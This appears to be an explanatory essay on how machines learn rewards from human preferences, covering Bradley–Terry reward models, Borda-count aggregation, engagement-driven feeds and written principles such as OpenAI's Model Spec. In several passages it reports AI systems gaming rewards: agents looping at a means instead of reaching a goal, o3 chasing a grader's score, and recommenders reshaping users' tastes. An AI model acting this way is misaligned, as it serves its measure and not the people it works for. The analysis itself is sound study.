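At the end, the machine has no real choice, so the advantage there is 0. A machine that treats advantages as rewards will keep moving, which is the right policy. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward always preserves the best policies. In their simulations, machines also learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on the same result.

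This is compatible with Marklund and colleagues' finding because the two learners attach reward to different things. One assigns a reward to each state, so a machine can keep collecting reward by staying at the means. The other assigns a reward to each action in each state, so it can penalise staying at the means without penalising passing through.

The defence therefore fails if a machine gets a reward for progress and keeps it after going back. Marklund and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist got a reward for moving closer to a goal, instead of for reaching it, and learned to circle the goal indefinitely.

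Errors can also cause trouble when the reward has the right form. Adding the same amount to the score of every action doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, so comparisons of such clips can't reveal the right amount. But if a task can end, this amount can determine whether the machine finishes it. If the machine can repeat a loop with a positive total, it will never stop. If every loop has a negative total, it will try to finish even when it would be better to carry on.

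Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the learned advantages in 1,080 simulated runs. One method treated them as rewards and maximised their total, and the other took the action with the highest advantage in each state. Results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the loops correctly predicted which method would do better. So mistaking advantage for reward was usually harmless, which may help explain why standard preference learning often works well despite its poor model of people. Including clips that continue past the end of the task, where the reward is 0, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

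When people train a language model by comparing single responses, the model usually picks each response without considering later ones. It therefore has no reason to linger at a means in order to collect more reward, and choosing the response with the highest advantage is the right policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, expect the difference between the preference models to matter more when language models learn from longer sequences of decisions.

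Agents playing Atari games have already become stuck in this way. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key, and Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The example comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues. They trained agents on comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. Such failures persisted when they froze the learned reward function, so that new comparisons could no longer correct it.

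However, in most of those experiments a program made the comparisons using the game's true rewards, so human foresight may not explain the mistake. A learner can also confuse means and ends because they appear in the same clip. If people prefer a clip in which the player climbs the ladder and takes the key, the comparison alone doesn't show which step earned the reward. *PAWS* (2026) points out the same ambiguity for advantages, and uses the learned function only on whole clips to avoid relying on scores for individual steps.

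### Which data would separate them

If people judge clips by bootstrapped return, a learner can estimate reward and state value separately. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so also placed a high value on the other corners. Although the two made different choices, the learner recovered the same reward function from both.

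Even on a grid of only 25 squares, the learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. It needed fewer if both clips in each pair ended on the same square, because the state values then cancelled out.

Clips that also start in the same state are even more useful, because comparing them reveals reward, whether people judge by partial return, bootstrapped return or regret. Suppose two clips start in the common state and reach the means by the second step. In the first, the machine waits for a step in the common state before moving. In the second, it moves at once and waits for a step at the means. Under all three models, people prefer the first clip by exactly 1, which is the true difference in reward between the two states.

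We could similarly ask Miriam to compare two mornings. On both, she starts at home and has her vaccination at ten, but on one she waits at home and on the other she spends an hour in the waiting room. If she would rather wait at home, the machine shouldn't infer from her trips to the clinic that she likes being there.

Another approach is to train people to judge a clip only by the rewards in it (its partial return), as the standard learner assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with the delivery game, and the training carried over to a different game. Training people to judge by regret worked in the original game but didn't carry over, perhaps because it was too tiring. Even when people had learned to judge by partial return, the reward functions inferred from their choices led to comparatively poor performance.

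People could also give their reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people label the reason for each preference, and the learner is trained to predict both the preferences and the reasons. If Miriam says she has injections "for my health", that helps rule out the idea that she enjoys them. But people don't always know their own motives, and the reason they give may itself be only a means to something else.

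To find out whether Miriam wants the vaccination for its own sake, the machine has to separate the vaccination from protection against flu, much as Batson gave people an easier way to relieve their distress. It could ask whether she would still go if she were already immune. If she says no, that is good evidence that she wants the vaccine as protection. If she says yes because of the day off work, it can ask whether she would still want the vaccine if everyone got the day off, whether or not they were vaccinated.

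## One reward for many people, moments and motives

A machine that serves only Miriam can ask her why she wants a vaccine, and she can explain. Companies that train language models usually combine the judgements of many people instead. These people, called annotators, read a prompt and two responses, and choose the one they prefer. The company then trains a reward model, a program that gives any response a single number, to predict their choices.

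### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual reward model relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β set to 1. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, 88 per cent of annotators should choose A.

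During training, each comparison adds a penalty of ln(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the total penalty.

The formula assumes that one reward explains everyone's choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this makes annotators interchangeable. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer one response, the formula implies that the other 30 misjudged a quality that everyone cares about equally. The assumption works well enough on tasks where people largely agree, but less well where they want different things.

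The formula also rules out circular preferences, as Koriyama and Liang (2026) note in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. A group can have these even if none of its members does. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three responses the same reward, which wrongly predicts an even split on every pair.

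One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no reward. It learns how likely people are to prefer any response to any other, then looks for the policy that does best against the strongest competing policy. Here, that policy would give each of the three responses a third of the time. Koriyama and Liang doubt that policies should always be optimised against the strongest competitor, and propose repeatedly replacing a response with one that people tend to prefer to it. Both methods can represent cycles, but they learn only what share of people prefer each response, not who those people are or how much they care.

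### A grant that most students do not need

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks its users, among other things, whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of the users have high incomes. Here are some invented numbers for how much each group gains or loses if the chatbot mentions the grant:

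| Students | Share of users | Effect of mentioning the grant |
|---|---|---|
| high-income | 80% | −1 |
| low-income | 20% | +20 |

Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 per student on average. But if each student chooses the response that is better for them, 80 per cent will choose the one that leaves it out. In a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices, the reward for leaving it out will be higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

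More data wouldn't help, because the students would make the same choices whether the grant was worth 1,000 or 0.1 to those who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when relevant differences between people are hidden, no method can always work out from comparisons which option has the higher average benefit.

Reinforcement learning can then magnify the mistake. In an idealised version, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(s × gap), where s measures how hard the training pushes towards high reward. Suppose the chatbot was at first equally likely to mention the grant or leave it out. If s is 1, the odds against mentioning it become 4 to 1. If s is 5, they become 1,024 to 1, so low-income students will almost never hear about it.

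Giving strong preferences more weight would help these students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Whether a company should aim for the highest average is also debatable. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that is worth 2 to everyone with one that is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality will prefer the first.

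If each person makes only one comparison, a population in which nobody cares looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Under some conditions, asking each person for two comparisons is enough to distinguish the two populations. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### A vote that nobody announced

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out how preference learning combines the preferences of people who differ in hidden ways. If there is unlimited data, every pair of responses comes up equally often, and the reward model can give each response any number, then the model ranks the responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

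Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers, from best to worst, as short, detailed, rambling, and the other 40 per cent rank them as detailed, rambling, short.

| Answer | Share preferring it to the short one | To the detailed one | To the rambling one | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
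| rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Most annotators prefer the short answer to the detailed one, but the detailed one gets the higher reward. The fitted rewards predict that 58 per cent of annotators would choose the detailed answer, but only 40 per cent do. If the company had left out the rambling answer, which nobody prefers to the detailed one, the short answer would have got the higher reward.

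The detailed answer may still be a good compromise, since it is nobody's last choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count generally favours answers that most people find acceptable, though critics complain that this rewards blandness. The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60 per cent claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's score would drop to 40 per cent and the short answer would win.

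Scores depend on which alternatives the company includes, so they can also change if a language model produces many near-copies of one answer. Procaccia and colleagues showed how to prevent this by giving less weight to responses that are similar to many others, though someone has to decide what counts as similar.

Real reward models also have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they calculate rewards from features of the text. The resulting scores can contradict even a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple case in which three responses differ in only one feature, with values of 0, 1 and 2. A reward proportional to that feature can rank them in only two of the six possible orders. Suppose the feature is length, and every annotator likes the medium response best and the short one least.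 The fitted reward will rise with length, so it will put the long response above the medium one.

Real reward models use many features, but similar reversals can happen whenever a model uses more than one feature. Nasipuri and colleagues developed a method that produces fewer reversals. On one set of real judgements, it reduced conflicts with majority or unanimous preferences by 16 per cent.

### Learning a spread of rewards

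To address the merging of different people's preferences, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible rewards for each response. They tested this on comparisons in which some annotators had judged how helpful the responses were and others how harmless. The reward model's input didn't include which criterion had been used, so the difference was hidden, like the students' incomes.

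The method detected the difference between the mixed judgements and the separate sets. The share of variation in reward that came from the responses themselves, rather than from something hidden, was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgements alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness judgements alone, but only 0.53 for the mixture.

They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. One version of the method preferred the harmful response for only 13 per cent when they scored each response near the bottom of its range of rewards. Scored this way, it agreed with annotators about helpfulness 66 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

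This caution makes sense when the disagreement is about harm. But a wide range shows only that something hidden affects people's judgements, not whose judgement should count. It doesn't solve the problem of the grant either, because an 80 to 20 split doesn't show how much the 20 per cent stand to gain.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward functions instead. For each pair of responses, the share of functions that score one higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. With five functions, one would give a higher score to mentioning the grant. Finding a perfect match is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works. But the researchers prove that a small set can come close, and in their experiments such sets matched annotators' disagreements better than any single reward function could.

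These functions need not correspond to real groups of people, because infinitely many mixtures of opinions would produce the same shares. The function that favours mentioning the grant may not represent low-income students on any other question. The company also has to decide how to use the functions. If the chatbot picked one at random each time, a low-income student would hear about the grant in only one in five conversations. Letting students choose a function would help only those who already knew what information they lacked.

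In this case it would be better to ask students about their income, so that the difference is no longer hidden. But a company can't ask about everything that might matter, and adapting a chatbot closely to each user may reinforce what that user already believes.

### What people click on and what they endorse

A single reward can also fail to represent one person, because their choices in the moment may conflict with what they want on reflection. Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking" gives one reason to expect such conflicts. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps. A host who refills the bowl may make things worse, though refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine.

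Kleinberg and colleagues model a social media user as having an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. The impulsive side moves on to the next post whenever the last one was tempting enough. Otherwise, the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. They count only the thoughtful side's preferences as what the user really wants.

Here is an invented example. While users are still interested, each post is worth 1 more to them than whatever else they could be doing, and once they have lost interest, it is worth 1 less. Each post has a 10 per cent chance of being the last that interests them, so they see ten worthwhile posts on average. Each post also has a 50 per cent chance of tempting them to the next, which adds an average of one post after they have lost interest. The table shows what happens if the platform changes its content:

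| Content | Worthwhile posts | Posts after losing interest | Total posts | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| interesting for twice as long | 20 | 1 | 21 | 19 |
| more tempting (90%) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| even more tempting (95%) | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

A platform that measures only the total number of posts will count all three changes as improvements. Users who can foresee the last outcome will stop visiting, so engagement may rise steadily and then suddenly collapse. In this model the platform is trying to make its users happy, and fails because it assumes that people want whatever they keep looking at.

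Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether something like this happens in practice. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Twitter based its ranking on predictions of engagement, such as whether the user would reply to a tweet or linger on it. The researchers showed users both sets in random order and asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

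The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary:

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with the most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| readers' feelings about their opponents | −0.17 |
| wish to see more such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| wish to see more such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

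Users slightly preferred Twitter's choices overall, so engagement carries some information about what people want. But they liked its political choices less than the most recent political tweets, even though Twitter's experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

An obvious fix is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing the ten tweets each user had rated highest from the twenty or so available. The selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

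People may therefore endorse being shielded from their opponents, but a platform might have good reason not to shield them. However, the simulation had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had already selected about half of them. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without increasing the number of tweets from the user's own side.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the broader values, such as caring and tradition, of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. The accounts that users followed tended to express values similar to the users' own, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those accounts' posts, the values that X's ranking promoted correlated negatively with the users' own, at −0.15.

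Replies may be part of the explanation. People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but this was much less true of replies, and Democrats replied slightly more to content that conflicted with their values. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If someone replies to argue, an algorithm that treats the reply as approval will show them more to argue with. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and the engagement data came from only 149 people. But the explanation suggests that part of the problem is treating different kinds of engagement as evidence of the same thing.

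### Preferences that the system changes

A system that tries to give people what they want can also change what they say they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form preferences while making choices instead of consulting a fixed ranking. After a difficult choice, for example, people tend to value the option they chose more than before and the other one less. They also judge a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate.

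Suppose Nora enjoys cello music at 6 out of 10 and talent shows at 4. A video service could recommend cello recitals, or show her talent shows until she enjoys them at 9 and has lost interest in the cello. The recitals are better by her present preferences, but the talent shows are better by the preferences she would end up with. A service that aims for the highest rating next year has a reason to change Nora's tastes to suit what it can easily supply.

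Giving priority to Nora's present preferences isn't enough to solve this, because people often want their tastes to develop. If she takes a course on opera, she may hope to enjoy it more by the end. Kanwal and Tran propose judging a system by how it influences preferences over time, including whether people can endorse the changes on reflection and whether the system caused them by manipulation. This is a better aim than satisfying whatever preferences result, but it requires a way to tell good influence from bad. Even Nora's later approval wouldn't prove that the influence was good, since the system may have shaped that approval too.

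### Several goals in one walk

Some of these difficulties come from combining a person's several goals into one reward too early. An observer might learn more by estimating a reward for each goal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, did this with 25 students who walked through a room in virtual reality. A grey path led across the room, past blue spheres and red cubes. The researchers told the students to follow the path, and in some trials also to collect the spheres, avoid the cubes, or do both.

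Their method, modular inverse reinforcement learning, gives each goal its own reward, r, and its own discount factor, γ. The value of a step is:

value = r₁γ₁^d₁ + r₂γ₂^d₂ + …

Each d is the distance to an object after the step. Boltzmann rationality links these values to the steps people take, so an observer can infer each r and γ from those steps.

The estimates changed with the instructions, as they should. Avoiding cubes had a larger weight when the researchers had asked for it, though students tended to avoid them anyway. The weights also carried over between tasks. Zhang and colleagues predicted the weights for the full task from two simpler ones, in which students followed the path and either collected spheres or avoided cubes:

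| | Spheres | Cubes (to avoid) | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight predicted from the simpler tasks | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
| weight estimated from the full task | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 |

In the full task, the method's predictions of which way students would go next were off by 28 degrees on average, compared with 51 degrees for a standard method that did not separate the goals. The standard method had to learn about every combination of objects from only a few short walks, which put it at a disadvantage whether or not the students were maximising a single reward. Its larger error therefore doesn't show that people lack a single reward.

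Separate discount factors can also explain behaviour that looks inconsistent. The average γ was about 0.77 for spheres and 0.68 for cubes, so the cubes mattered mainly when they were close. If a sphere and a cube are side by side, then from ten steps away the sphere adds 0.013 to the value of approaching and the cube subtracts 0.009. From two steps away, the sphere adds 0.11 and the cube subtracts 0.19. A student may therefore walk towards the pair and then turn away. An observer who assumed a single discount factor might take this for a change of mind, like Alice's outside the doughnut shop.

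The method worked partly because the researchers already knew the goals, and partly because the spheres and cubes were in different places. Nora's goals are harder to separate because the same visit both gives her father company and relieves her guilt.

### Why action requires trade-offs

A good argument for keeping a single reward is that people and machines have to choose one action at a time. A student can't walk left towards a sphere and right along the path at once, and neither can a simulated agent with several selves, because it has only one body. Zhang's method therefore adds up the separate values before choosing a step.

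A chatbot's behaviour can involve a trade-off even if nobody has put numbers on it. Suppose a chatbot mentions the Pell Grant when 10 per cent of its users need it, but not when only 1 per cent do. If this comes from weighing total benefits against total downsides, it implies that the benefit to a student who needs the grant is between 9 and 99 times the downside for one who doesn't. The company may never have thought about that ratio, and might choose a different one if it did. Writing down a single reward would make the ratio explicit, so that people could criticise it.

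This is a reason to combine goals when choosing, but it doesn't require learning them as one number from the start. In the experiment with helpful and harmless responses, a reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response to 52 per cent of the trick prompts. One trained only on harmlessness did so for 4 per cent, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A chatbot needs both, and a company that keeps the two scores separate can decide how much weight to give each and change the weights later. If it trains on the mixture instead, the weights depend on what the data happens to contain.

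The argument also doesn't show that the weights must stay the same everywhere, or that every value allows trade-offs, since some people may have strict priorities.

### Norms and written principles

With all these repairs, the machine still aims to satisfy people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that it should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should try to be a good assistant, which is different from doing whatever its user or the average annotator prefers.

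On this view, annotators' choices are evidence about the standards. If the company asks annotators which response is less harmful, they judge harm and may not personally want to see either response. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think it is a mistake to describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as recovering a "true reward function" from someone's head.

This gives a better answer about the grant than any of the ways of counting votes. A good college adviser tells students about financial aid they may qualify for, even if most of the adviser's students are rich. The 80 per cent who would rather not hear about it are telling the company what interests them, which doesn't settle what a good adviser should do. Knowing the role also helps with the problem of engagement, since being hard to stop talking to doesn't make someone a good adviser.

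But people also disagree about what a good assistant does. Some think it should warn a user who asks about a risky diet, while others think it should answer the question and leave the decision to the user. If annotators judge by different standards, a single reward model will merge those standards just as it merged the students' preferences. The role itself may also be bad, so we still need a way to judge which standards a machine should follow.

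Companies increasingly state such standards in writing. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants people to be able to understand AI and help shape it. A written principle has an advantage here over a learned reward, because people can point to the sentence they object to.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional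 norms, which is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. But faithfulness to human intent comes first, so people's wishes remain central.

Writing a principle down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. According to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text and is exploring new ways to train them. If that training scores answers by how well they fit the text, it will again turn several values into one number, and a model may learn to do whatever the grader scores highly, as o3 did.

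Halpern and colleagues note that a written set of principles also comes from combining different people's views, and that someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the spec's new examples have answers that several considerations support, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

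An assistant might face a difficult case if Nora asked it to write to her father saying she is ill, so that she could go hiking for once. Faithfulness to her intent and respect for her agency are reasons to write the message. Care for her father is a reason to suggest telling him the truth, or to offer to help find him company for the afternoon. Even if the assistant knows all five values, it must still decide how much weight to give his loneliness against her free Sunday.
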